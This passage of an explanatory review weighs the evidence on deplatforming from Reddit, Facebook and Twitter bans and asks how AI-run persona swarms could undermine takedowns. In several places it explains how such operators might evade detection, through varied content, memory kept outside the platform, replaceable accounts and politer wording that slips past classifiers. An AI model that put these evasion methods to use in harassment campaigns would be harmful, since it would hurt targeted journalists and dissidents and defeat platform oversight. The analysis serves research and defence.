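# Deplatforming evidence and the containment of AI-run harassment campaigns

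## What removal is meant to do, and what automated personas change

Deplatforming is the removal of a person, community or website from an online service it depends on. A social network may ban a user, a site such as Reddit may close a discussion group, and a hosting company may drop a customer's website. Platforms use it against crime, extremism and organised harassment. Almost all the research on whether it works concerns human harassers, whose time and interest are limited. Language models now allow one operator to post as many invented people and to replace any that a platform removes.

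Replacement was a problem before that. In April 2022 a network of fake accounts on Twitter (now X) began attacking Jiayang Fan, a staff writer at the New Yorker, under a hashtag that called her a traitor. In *Smart Asian women are the new targets of CCP global online repression*, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, traced the hashtag to at least 367 fake accounts. They also found 112 accounts that had sent more than 500 tweets about Muyi Xiao, a New York Times reporter, within 24 hours; 54 of those accounts had been created on a single day in April. Twitter told the broadcaster VOA in June that it had suspended more than 400 accounts in response.

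The abuse continued after the suspensions. In a follow-up that autumn, *Musk’s Twitter takeover comes as the CCP steps up its targeting*, ASPI reported that hostile tweets had reached Fan every few minutes on 27 October. One post by Jane Wang, an activist in Britain, had drawn more than 588 replies, all from fake accounts. The accounts attacking Wang typically had names in the default format that Twitter gives new accounts. ASPI did not count messages on the same basis before and after the suspensions, so they may have reduced the abuse without ending it. Twitter tied the accounts to Spamouflage, a network that it attributes to the Chinese government. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to any such link "without evidence".

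Twitter's suspension of those 400 accounts was a takedown, meaning a single act of removal, of any size, by a platform or an infrastructure company. The accounts were a case of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the industry's term for accounts that work together while deceiving others about who runs them. They were probably not AI personas, meaning accounts whose posts and replies a language model writes in a sustained fictional identity. ASPI found AI only in some of the profile pictures. The tweets also followed office hours. Over eleven days in October, 92% of the abusive tweets that mentioned Vicky Xu, an ASPI fellow, were posted between nine and five Beijing time, with a dip around lunch.

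### Four ways a removal can work

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), a study of the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, gives the usual rationale for deplatforming, which is that it should restrict the spread of abusive speech, make it harder for hate groups to recruit and organise, and so protect individuals from harm. A removal can work because members give up, because the harassers lose their audience, because organisers lose contact with their followers, or because coming back takes money or effort. Members giving up and organisers losing contact both depend on the harassers being many separate people. Automation also weakens the other two mechanisms, though they don't depend on this.

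A ban can shrink a community because many of its members give up. A small core writes most of the posts, and the rest are casual members. To continue, a casual member has to find out where the others went, register there and form a new habit, and many will not bother. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) summarizes earlier literature as showing that bans drive a large share of users off the platform, while a few evade the ban and carry on. AI personas do not lose interest. An operator with 500 of them is one motivated person, closer to a single core member than to a community of 500, so there is no casual majority for the ban to drive away.

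Loss of audience is a loss of reach, the number of real people who see or engage with an account's content. Reach tends to fall during migration, the movement of removed users to another platform or site. The same paper cites a finding that users whom Twitter had banned for toxic behaviour became more active on Gab, a more permissive network, but lost their audience. An AI persona that has spent months collecting followers stands to lose them in the same way. Hostile replies, however, reach the audience of the post they sit under and appear in the target's notifications whether or not the sender has followers. A day-old account can therefore send them about as effectively as an old one, unless the platform filters replies from new accounts.

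Organisers of harassment campaigns need a channel to their followers because they name the target and rely on the followers to act. If a platform closes the forum or group, the organiser has to find those people again. The operator of a set of AI personas has no followers to find, and instructs the personas through software on machines that the social platform does not control. The nearest equivalent to the organiser's channel is the operator's access to a language model, which a company such as OpenAI can withdraw, but not from someone who runs a downloadable model at home.

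Removal also makes a banned user spend money and labour to return. Ban evasion is a return to the same platform under a new account after a ban, and *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of countermeasures, lists the creation of "minion accounts" among the reactions to a ban. Each account needs an email address, perhaps a phone number, and some labour to make it look like a person. A US prosecution of 34 Chinese police officers for harassing critics abroad indicates how much labour this can take. According to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, their unit created thousands of fake personas, gave new members a guide to opening accounts with temporary email addresses, and rewarded officers who ran several personas without detection. An FBI affidavit that SC Media quoted describes shifts of four to ten officers around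 the clock. These are allegations, and the defendants remain at large. If the allegations are roughly right, much of the unit's expense was paying people to write, and a language model can do most of the writing. The operator would still have to pay for accounts and pass any checks the platform adds.

Raising that price has a weaker effect on harassers than on ordinary spammers. In *SoK*, a taxonomy of online abuse built from more than 150 papers and news articles, Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues point out that defenders can fight cybercrime by disrupting whatever makes it profitable, which leaves the fake accounts without a purpose. They see no equivalent for harassment, where the motives are ideology, disaffection and control. A spammer stops when an account costs more than it earns, but a police unit with a standing order to harass someone doesn't need its accounts to make money and can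 continue as long as its budget allows.

Researchers often use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of a ban from changes that would have happened anyway. The method compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If posting falls by 40% among members of a banned community and by 10% among comparable users elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ban is a drop of 30 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if posting would have changed equally in both groups without the ban.

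The method works reasonably well for human communities because it follows accounts, and a person who stops posting under one name has often stopped posting altogether. It can mislead badly when personas are replaceable. The removed accounts stop posting by definition, but their operator can continue under other names that the analyst cannot link to them, some of which may even be in the comparison group. Researchers would need to measure the operator's total output, which platforms can rarely observe and outside researchers almost never can.

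### Scripted bots, AI personas and swarms

The fullest account of what automation might add comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal Science. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents (programs that choose and carry out actions themselves) with five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and a memory.
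2. They pursue common goals while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people answer.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Platforms detect coordinated accounts mostly by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent. Automated personas that vary their content and timing remove that clue. Memory stored outside the platform could let a new account resume where a suspended one stopped. An operator already present on several platforms has less to rebuild after a ban on one of them.

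Schroeder and colleagues devote one paragraph of the article to harassment. They argue that swarms of thousands of AI personas can cheaply direct tailored abuse at politicians, dissidents, academics, whistleblowers and journalists, while adapting to the target's responses and looking like a spontaneous crowd. They write that the target may have withdrawn from public life by the time a monitoring team has distinguished the campaign from genuine criticism.

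That paragraph is a projection. It cites no case or study, and the article describes its pathways of harm in general as "conditional claims". None of the documented cases involves a swarm harassing a person. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a human-operated campaign on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Deepfakes circulated in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, apparently so that language models will absorb them in training. The reason to expect a harassment swarm is that its components exist. That is a fair reason to prepare, but it is not evidence of how well a takedown would work.

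Much of what people call a bot attack is the work of a scripted botnet, which posts or reposts fixed material according to fixed rules and is far simpler than an automated persona. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) describes accounts on X that left advertisements for sexual content under popular Chinese-language posts and crowded out genuine replies. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, believes that similar spam during the Chinese protests of 2022 came from bots that really were promoting their services and buried the protest posts only by coincidence.

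Human-directed AI personas are a step up in automation, with people choosing the targets and the message and a model writing the text. OpenAI found Spamouflage doing this in April 2024, when one account on X posted a model-written criticism of the Chinese dissident Cai Xia and a cluster of others replied with more. According to OpenAI, all ten comments under the post came from the operation's own accounts. Other operations have used AI at this level for propaganda. The Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts in what it called an AI-enhanced Russian bot farm, and in October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described an Iranian operation that combined invented journalists with mass commenting.

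An autonomous swarm would choose and revise its own tactics. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) define swarms more carefully than the Science article did. They don't count a flood of AI-generated text as a swarm in itself, nor a set of accounts that reposts central messages on a schedule, nor a team of people who use a model to run many accounts. They distinguish four levels: AI-assisted writing, coordinated personas under human direction, multi-agent campaigns that adapt with reduced supervision, and swarms that revise their own goals. They treat the last level as speculative. As of October 2026, they find no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect hybrids of people and AI to come first.

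It is debatable how reassuring that is. Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior* reported, citing the researchers behind the Science article, that a good swarm would be hard to detect, so the extent of any current use is unknown. Nobody seems to be keeping a systematic count, either. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking publicly whether anybody was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment.

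Producing enough posts is no longer the obstacle to a harassment campaign. *When Agents Talk*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), documented coordinated campaigns on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. But people typically configure and oversee the agents there, and Moltbook welcomes automated accounts, so the campaigns there offer little evidence of how long one would last on a platform that tries to keep such accounts out. For now, the realistic case to plan for is a persona directed by a person, who can tire, run out of money or face prosecution.

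### Harm without an audience

Most of the worry about AI swarms concerns propaganda, and reach is a sensible measure of propaganda because a false story that nobody reads has failed. Thomas and colleagues distinguish harassment from disinformation by intent. Disinformation campaigns try to change the perceptions of as many people as possible, while a harasser wants to hurt or control a particular target, regardless of any other effect.

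One category in their taxonomy, "overloading", closely fits the attacks on Fan and Wang. The attacker forces the target to sort through hundreds of notifications or comments, or jams the channel altogether. The target must see the attack and the attacker must have some means of amplification, but no onlookers are needed. Amplification used to require recruiting a crowd or employing a shift of officers, but one person with a computer can now do it using AI personas.

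An attack of this kind can therefore succeed even if only its target sees it. ASPI made this point in response to commentators who had dismissed the Chinese operations as low in impact because few real users engaged with them. Engagement figures, it argued, leave out the distress of the women who receive the messages and the fear of others who might be next. In a 2022 survey by the International Center for Journalists, reported by VOA, nearly three quarters of the women journalists who responded had experienced online threats. Of those, 30% said they censored themselves on social media and 20% had stopped posting entirely. The survey covers threats from every source and relies on self-reports, so it cannot show what fake accounts in particular achieve. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a hint of their effect. It describes a Chinese police operation with hardly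 any visible engagement whose staff claimed in status reports that some dissidents had cut back their activity or given up, though the staff had good reason to exaggerate.

Some kinds of abuse still depend on reach. Publishing a person's home address, or impersonating them to ruin their reputation, works only if other people see it, so a takedown that shrinks the audience directly reduces the harm. A barrage of hostile replies depends much less on reach, because each reply does its damage when the target reads it. Suspending the account an hour later prevents further messages but doesn't undo the harm from those the target has already read.

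The relevant measure is then account lifetime, the time or number of messages between an account's first use and its removal. In the October 2022 attacks on Xu, ASPI counted about 582 tweets from at least 199 accounts, or roughly three per account. At that rate, a platform could suspend every account after its third message and Xu would still receive nearly all of the abuse.

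## Bans inside a single platform and their effect on activity, abuse and reach

Most research on bans measures whether users leave, post less or write less abusively after a platform closes their forum or removes their leaders. Hardly any of it counts the messages that reach a target. Much of this work is about Reddit, because researchers could download nearly every public comment there until 2023. In the cases below, Reddit closed forums, called subreddits, but left the members' accounts alone, so their later comments on other subreddits stayed visible.

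### Reddit's 2015 bans

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers, where members posted pictures of overweight people for ridicule. In August it closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) tracked 22,211 accounts that had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 that had done so in r/CoonTown. They matched each one to an outside account of similar age, posting volume and karma (the sum of votes on a user's comments). They drew the matches from 200 other subreddits that the members also frequented, which the researchers took to be the forums Reddit might otherwise have banned.

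After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate accounts stopped posting, compared with 10% of the accounts they were matched with. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%. Its members also deleted their accounts more often, at 21% compared with 13% of their matches. Most members of both forums stayed on Reddit, and those who stayed posted about as much as their matches.

Their language seemed to change far more. Software picked out the 100 words most distinctive of each forum, and the researchers kept only those used mainly as hate speech, 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. Before the bans, members used these words more often than their matches did. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. The researchers also reran the calculation as if Reddit had banned other pairs of subreddits, chosen at random, and rarely got a drop as large.

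Part of that fall comes from how it was measured. The word lists came from the banned forums, and the "before" counts include what members had written there. Someone who used racial slurs only in r/CoonTown, and behaved the same elsewhere after it closed, would count as a large improvement. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) raise this objection in *Can hate speech be banned online?*. Reddit did host less hate speech after the bans, but the 91% and 81% figures overstate how much users changed their behaviour.

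The subreddits that took in the displaced members provide better evidence. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 subreddits where r/fatpeoplehate members had at least doubled their posting, and 275 where r/CoonTown members had. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether later data depart from it. The use of hate words did not rise significantly among the newcomers or among other people posting there. Those other people would include any displaced members who had returned under new names, so the result is also evidence against large numbers of them doing so, at least in those subreddits.

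Some members tried to regroup in new subreddits, such as r/fatpeoplehate1 and r/wedislikefatpeople, straight after the ban. Chandrasekharan and colleagues report that Reddit closed some of these before they reached critical mass and that the others became inactive within weeks. A replacement forum has to be easy for old members to find, so it is also easy for the platform to find.

### The Great Ban of 2020

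On 29 June 2020, Reddit changed its rules to forbid hateful content and closed around 2,000 subreddits, which researchers call the Great Ban. Two teams have estimated its effects using difference-in-differences and disagree about whether people left.

In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) studied the 15 most popular of the banned subreddits. They followed 16,828 users who had commented in at least one of the 15 every month from December 2019 to March 2020. They compared them with about 17,000 users of r/AskReddit, r/politics and r/worldnews, large forums whose topics overlapped with those of the banned ones. The estimates use comments made outside the banned subreddits for seven months before and after the ban, which avoids the mechanical effect in the 2015 figures.

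Of the regulars who had also been commenting elsewhere on Reddit, 15.6% stopped commenting for the whole seven months after the ban, compared with about 2% of the comparison group. Among those who stayed, the average toxicity score fell by 4.1%, from 0.147 to 0.141. The score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a text abusive.

About 5% of the users who stayed raised their toxicity score by more than 0.1, or roughly 70% of the average. Changes of more than 0.25 in either direction were rare, but in 11 of the 15 subreddits the increases among these extreme cases outweighed the decreases. Cima and colleagues call the users who became more toxic "resentful". A user's average over a few comments can vary widely by chance, so the researchers repeated the analysis on users with steady, substantial activity and found the same pattern.

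Cima and colleagues consider the damage limited, because only 16% of the remaining users became both more toxic and more active, while 38% declined on both measures. Other users also didn't reward the extra toxicity with more upvotes. That assessment is reasonable for Reddit as a whole, but it is less reassuring for someone targeted by one of the resentful users. A harasser doesn't need upvotes, and the average can fall by 4.1% even if a few people become far more abusive.

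Di Lizia and Shevchenko analyzed almost every comment posted on Reddit in 2020, about 1.8 billion after removing bots. They reconstructed a list of 112 banned subreddits and identified 189,000 people who had commented in one of them between January and March. They compared these people with everyone else on Reddit and excluded comments in the banned subreddits from the analysis.

The economists found no sign that the bans made more members leave Reddit. The members most committed to the banned forums commented more on the rest of Reddit afterwards. The paper reports this increase as 10% in its introduction and about 5% in its results, and attributes it to users of left-wing forums. Comments by former members contained about 20% fewer slurs. Most of that drop remained when the economists compared people within the same discussion thread, so it did not come only from members moving to politer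 forums.

The studies probably disagree about departures because they included different users. Cima and colleagues studied people who were active every month and had the most to lose. Di Lizia and Shevchenko included anyone who had commented at least once, and many of those people would barely have noticed the ban. The comparison groups also matter, because between 10% and 16% of the matched accounts in 2015 became inactive without any ban, which makes the 2% in the later study look unusually low. If the users of r/AskReddit and the news forums were especially loyal to Reddit, comparing 15.6% with 2% exaggerates the effect of the ban.

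The 4% and 20% figures for language are easier to reconcile. Toxicity classifiers are sensitive to ordinary swearing, which Reddit had not prohibited, while a list of slurs is closer to what the new rule covered. A list misses coded insults invented to evade moderators. Even so, 20% is probably the best available estimate of how much a forum ban changes what members write elsewhere, because it excludes the banned forums and compares people in the same conversations.

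Di Lizia and Shevchenko favour norms as the explanation for why people used fewer slurs. In their account, people who spend time where slurs are normal carry the habit into other discussions, then gradually lose it once the forum has gone. This fits the decline, which took about ten weeks to level off. Fear of punishment fits less well, since Reddit had banned forums without punishing their users. Former members did not regroup elsewhere on the site. They replied to each other more often for one week, probably to talk about the ban, and then no more often than before.

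### Comparing bans on Reddit

Two episodes are a thin basis for generalising about bans. Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *The Big Ban Theory*, have assembled a dataset of 25 moderation decisions from 2015 to 2023, covering 339,125 users and 38.7 million messages. It records activity for three months before and after each decision in a common format. For 14 of the 15 bans that it tracks within Reddit, members wrote fewer comments elsewhere on the site afterwards by a margin of more than 10%. The counts for seven of the 15 give these changes:

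| Banned subreddit | Year | Members still commenting elsewhere on Reddit | Change in their comments elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | 2020 | 94% | +1% |
| r/The_Donald | 2020 | 82% | −28% |
| r/GenderCritical | 2020 | 72% | −23% |
| r/ShitNeoconsSay | 2020 | 61% | −36% |
| r/Incels | 2017 | 79% | −33% |
| r/GunsForSale | 2018 | 84% | −85% |
| r/DarkNetMarkets | 2018 | 52% | −86% |

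Reddit closed the four forums from 2020 on the same day, but the change in their members' commenting ranged from a slight rise to a fall of more than a third. The rise among members of r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum and the largest of those banned, fits the finding that left-wing users became more active. Commenting fell most among members of two trading forums, perhaps because they had come to Reddit to trade.

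The dataset also covers quarantines, in which Reddit leaves a forum open but puts a warning in front of it and removes it from search results. In the three months after a quarantine, comments inside the forum fell by 21% in r/The_Donald and by 83% in r/GenZedong. This milder measure can evidently reduce activity more than some bans do, although the two aren't directly comparable because comments are counted inside the forum after a quarantine but elsewhere after a ban.

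Cerulli and colleagues supply no comparison groups, so their figures show changes after each decision but do not estimate its effect. If Reddit as a whole was quieter in the later three months, every figure for that period understates how much commenting the ban left in place. However, a site-wide trend cannot easily explain the differences among forums that closed on the same day. Those differences are large enough that the result of banning one community is a poor predictor of the result for another.

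### Removing the leaders

A platform can also remove the people who run a community and leave the rest of it in place. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and could see what people viewed as well as what they posted. They sampled 26,359 people from the organisations' audiences, defined as those who had seen more than four pieces of content from the removed members in the previous month or had interacted with them directly.

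Because the removals happened at different times, Thomas and Wahedi could compare an audience that had just lost its leaders with audiences that had not yet lost theirs. The timing depended on when Facebook's investigators had enough evidence, not on how the audience was behaving, which makes the comparison more credible than most in this field.

Audience members saw an average of 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day before the removals and about a tenth less afterwards. The fall persisted when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members, so the loss of those posts does not fully explain it. Audience members also interacted less with one another. They wrote slightly less hateful content, but they wrote less overall, and the hateful share did not change.

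By contrast, the quarter of the audience that had seen the most from the removed leaders at first viewed and posted more hateful content. To see whether this lasted, Thomas and Wahedi extended the study from 44 to 73 days and added a comparison group of otherwise similar Facebook users. By the end of the longer period, even the most exposed quarter was viewing and posting less hate than it would have without the removals.

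Thomas and Wahedi argue that removing all the leaders at once makes it hard to rebuild. A leader who returns under a new name has to behave differently to avoid detection, which makes the new account harder for old followers to recognise, and no surviving account can direct them to it. Their data fit this explanation. If the leaders had quickly recovered their audience, its members would have gone back to seeing as much hateful content as before, but they did not. Outsiders cannot check the result because Meta does not release the individual data and the study used Facebook's own classifier to identify hateful content.

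### Twitter after 6 January 2021

The largest removal in this literature came after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Twitter suspended Donald Trump's account and about 70,000 others. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) used a panel of more than 500,000 active users to compare those who had followed the suspended accounts with those who had not, before 6 January and after 12 January.

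Misinformation circulated less after the suspensions, and followers of the suspended accounts who were still on Twitter tended to share less of it. The number of panel members sharing content from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. Part of this decline is again mechanical, because Twitter suspended some of the most active sharers. The change among the remaining followers is more informative, because they could have kept sharing misinformation.

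It is hard to know how much of that change Twitter caused, because the riot, the suspension of a sitting president and the change of government all fell within the same few weeks. People who followed the suspended accounts may also have reacted to these events differently from people who didn't. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) tried to separate the effects of the news from those of the suspensions. They paired 1,778 Twitter accounts, whose owners had answered a survey about their politics, with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly beforehand.

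Immediately after the suspensions, the Twitter users shared news from more partisan sources, a shift Buntain and Snegovaya liken to moving from the Washington Post to HuffPost. Over the following year, the users drifted back towards the centre. The Reddit accounts showed neither change. The initial shift on Twitter resembles the short backlash on Facebook, although sharing partisan news is very different from harassment and the two studies measured quite different groups.

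Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied the same suspensions in relation to vaccine misinformation. Content from the community around Trump's account fell sharply below the level predicted from earlier data, then partly recovered. They caution that the suspensions look successful if one looks only at that community. The same caution applies to harassment, because a platform that reports only on the network it has removed will nearly always report a success.

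### Bans on well-known individuals

Some harassment starts with one prominent person, whose followers then continue it. Twitter banned the political commentator Milo Yiannopoulos in 2016 after he targeted the actress Leslie Jones, and the radio host Alex Jones in 2018 after he harassed a CNN reporter. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) studied these two bans and that of the comedian Owen Benjamin in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, using 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban.

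Posts mentioning the three banned men fell by an average of 92%, and the number of people posting about them fell by 90%. Their supporters tweeted about 13% less after the bans, and the toxicity scores of those supporters' tweets fell by about 6%. Jhaver and colleagues used interrupted time series without a comparison group, so the smaller changes among supporters are less certain than the drop in mentions.

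*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examines 165 bans of 101 influencers. Because banned influencers might attract an audience elsewhere, the researchers measured attention across the web, using Google searches for each person's name and views of their Wikipedia page. They compared each banned influencer with others whom a platform banned later, reasoning that both were the kind of person who gets banned.

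Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the banned person were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and Wikipedia views were 43% lower. The uncertainty is considerable, with 95% confidence intervals of 46% to 75% for Google and 24% to 57% for Wikipedia. Bans also tend to come at the height of a scandal, when attention is likely to decline anyway. Comparing banned people with people who were banned later only partly solves this problem, because the latter were not at the height of a scandal at the time.

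The effect was roughly 60% weaker for the third of influencers who had attracted the most attention before the ban, presumably because they had newspapers, broadcasters and large mailing lists to fall back on. Both temporary and permanent bans reduced attention, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that platforms should consider temporary bans, particularly for influencers with a wide audience. If a temporary ban can have a lasting effect, bans must work partly by interrupting people's routine of following someone, which they do not fully resume when the person comes back.

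### Who drops out of the data

Studies of language after a ban can only measure people who are still writing, and they are not a random sample of those who were there before. In the Great Ban data, the people who left had an average toxicity score of 0.167 before the ban, compared with 0.147 for those who stayed. Comparing everybody before the ban with those who stayed after it would show a fall of about 6%, but roughly a third of that fall would come from the most toxic members leaving rather than from anybody changing their behaviour.

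Cima and colleagues avoid this by comparing the same people before and after. But a subtler problem remains. Chandrasekharan and colleagues explain in a footnote that their estimate assumes the members who kept their accounts would also have kept them without the ban, and that the matched users would have kept theirs if Reddit had banned their forums too. If the ban drove away the members who would never have moderated their language, the estimate applies only to the more adaptable members who stayed.

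When an account goes silent, its owner may have lost interest, moved to another site or opened a new account under a different name. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which, and that some of the accounts may have been throwaways from the start. On Twitter, 443 of the 1,778 accounts that Buntain and Snegovaya followed were gone or inactive at the last check. Conservatives were more likely to be among them, so some of the drift towards the centre could reflect who was left. Counting posts on one site also understates what people do after a ban because they spread across several others, according to *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*.

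The Reddit studies remove bots before analysis, which matters little for findings about human communities but greatly limits what the studies can show about automated ones. Cima and colleagues discarded 741 accounts, 4% of their regulars, for posting more than one comment at exactly the same moment. Di Lizia and Shevchenko used a similar rule and dropped about 300 million comments. Cerulli and colleagues also require at least ten messages in the moderated forum within three months. The accounts that attacked Vicky Xu in October 2022 sent about three messages each, so most of them would have fallen below that threshold. AI personas that post at human speed would pass the bot filter, and those run by the same operator would be counted as separate people.

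These studies measure almost nothing about harm to targets. Slurs per comment, average toxicity and Google searches show how harassers speak or how well known their leaders are. Jhaver and colleagues did not count the messages that Leslie Jones or the CNN reporter received before and after the bans. Thomas and Wahedi come closest. They found that hateful interactions with people outside the audience also fell in the longer run, but they don't report how many of those people were targets of a campaign. A ban could halve the number of abusers and still leave a particular victim with as much abuse as before, if the remaining half were the ones targeting that victim.

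### Names, habits and norms

The results for influencers depend on followers recognizing a name. As Jhaver and colleagues note, Twitter quickly bans any new account that a deplatformed celebrity opens under his real name, and Alex Jones's followers would have little interest in an account he ran under another name. Nobody searches Google for a disposable AI persona, and its operator can give the next one any name. The exception is a persona with its own following, which its operator would lose after a ban, much as Jones did.

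Departures from Reddit after a ban depend largely on habit. The people who left had lost a community they visited every month, and some of them did not find the rest of Reddit worth the trouble. AI-run personas have no such habit, and an operator who gave up would silence all of them at once, whereas 15.6% of the affected Reddit users left.

If Di Lizia and Shevchenko are right, slurs fell by 20% because people dropped habits of speech they had learned on a forum. An AI persona's language depends on the instructions and examples its operator supplies, and closing a subreddit changes neither. The operator might also tell the personas to avoid slurs to escape detection. This would count as an improvement on the researchers' measure, even though the target would receive the same number of hostile messages in politer wording.

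The findings from Facebook and the Twitter suspensions are more likely to apply to AI-run campaigns, because they concern what happened to human followers after a platform removed the accounts they followed. If an operator uses AI personas to stir up real people against a target, removing all the personas at once may disperse those people much as earlier removals dispersed the audiences of the hate organisations. The effect would be weaker if the operator had kept a list of the followers and could contact them again from new accounts. Leaders on Facebook could in principle have done that too, but they would have had to write to thousands of people one at a time, which an operator with a language model can do with little effort.

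## Where banned communities went, and whether they became more extreme

Most members of Reddit's banned forums stayed on Reddit, but some followed their community to another site. Critics of deplatforming argue that moving makes matters worse, because the members end up among like-minded people on a site with hardly any moderators. Studies mostly find that communities shrink when they move. They often find that communities also become more toxic, but the cause is much harder to establish.

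### Three explanations for a more toxic community

People tend to call such a rise in toxicity radicalization, but the word covers three different claims. The first is selection, in which the most committed and abusive members are the ones who move. The second is individual change, in which people become more extreme than they were, perhaps because of the ban or the company they now keep. The third is that people think as they did before, but looser rules let them write things that Reddit's moderators would have removed.

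Selection alone can produce a large rise in the rate of abusive posts. Suppose a forum has 1,000 equally active members, of whom 100 are abusive in 30% of their posts and the other 900 in 5%. The overall rate is 7.5%. If the 100 abusive members move to a new site along with 100 of the others, the rate there will be 17.5%, even though no one's behavior has changed.

For the target of a harassment campaign, individual change is the most worrying of the three explanations, because a person who has become more abusive may be more abusive on any site. Selection only relocates existing abusers, and looser rules mostly affect what people write on the sites that have them. Researchers can partly separate the explanations by choosing whom to compare.

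| Comparison | Could selection explain a rise in toxicity? | Could looser rules explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the old site with everyone on the new site | Yes | Yes |
| The same people on the old site and the new site | No | Yes |
| People who joined the new site with similar people who did not, using only their posts on the old site | Partly | No |
| The same people on one site before and after its rules change | No | Yes, and the comparison tests this |

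### r/The_Donald and r/Incels

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting there. Its moderators had already set up a backup site, thedonald.win, and advertised it at the top of the forum. The other community was r/Incels, a forum for self-described "involuntary celibates" that had links to anti-feminist movements. Reddit banned it in November 2017, and a former core member opened incels.co.

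Both communities shrank. The researchers fitted one straight line to the daily figures for the 120 days before the move and another to the 120 days after it, leaving out 15 days on each side because people were registering in bulk. They then measured the gap between the lines at the moment of the move. The_Donald lost about 14,400 posts a day, or 55% of its earlier average. Its daily users fell by 65% and its daily newcomers by 30%. The incel community's daily posts fell by 73%. Its losses of daily users and newcomers were larger than the earlier averages, which is possible because rapid growth had pushed both figures above those averages by the time of the ban.

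Posting on thedonald.win then rose by about 120 posts a day, fast enough to make up the loss within four months. But the increase seems to have been a reaction to the killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and the protests that followed. When the researchers left out the period after 24 May, they found no recovery.

The average user of the new sites posted more per day than the average user had on Reddit, by 31% for The_Donald and 123% for the incels. To find out whether individuals had become more active, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites. They found 8,651 for The_Donald and 286 for the incels, about 20% and 13% of the new sites' users. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit. In r/The_Donald they had written an average of 127 posts in four months, compared with 37 for all users. After the move they posted less, by roughly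 43% for a typical member of The_Donald and 31% for a typical incel. Activity per user was therefore higher on the new sites because more active users were more likely to move there.

The heaviest posters cut back most, to about a quarter of their former output. This counts against the fear that a ban makes the most committed users more active, although people whom researchers select because they posted unusually often in one period tend to post less in the next anyway.

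The two communities differed more on toxicity. The researchers measured the share of posts with a toxicity score above 0.8 among those that mentioned one of the community's fixations, such as "leftist" or "feminism". For The_Donald, this share jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. Among members with matching usernames, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32%, so selection cannot fully explain the increase. These members also used "we" and similar words 20% more and "they" 8% more, which the researchers treat as signs of identification with the group. The incels showed no significant change in toxicity or pronoun use, though those with matching usernames used about 10% more hostile words.

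The 32% figure covers only people who wrote at least one toxic post on each site, so it leaves out anyone who started or stopped writing toxic posts after the move. It also cannot separate changes in individuals from the effect of looser moderation. The forum's written rules barely changed with the move, but Reddit's staff no longer helped enforce them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the loss of Reddit's moderation explains the rise.

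The total amount of toxic material probably still fell. If the 42% rise applied to every kind of post, a 55% fall in posting would have left the new site with about 64% as many toxic posts as the old one. This study did not measure harm to targets either, so it remains unclear whether a smaller but more toxic community does less harm.

### Who moved to Voat

Voat was a copy of Reddit with very little moderation. It opened in 2014, took in several communities that Reddit had banned, and closed in December 2020. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared two of these communities: r/fatpeoplehate, which Reddit banned in 2015, and r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, which it banned in September 2018. Their estimates imply the following split in the six months after each ban:

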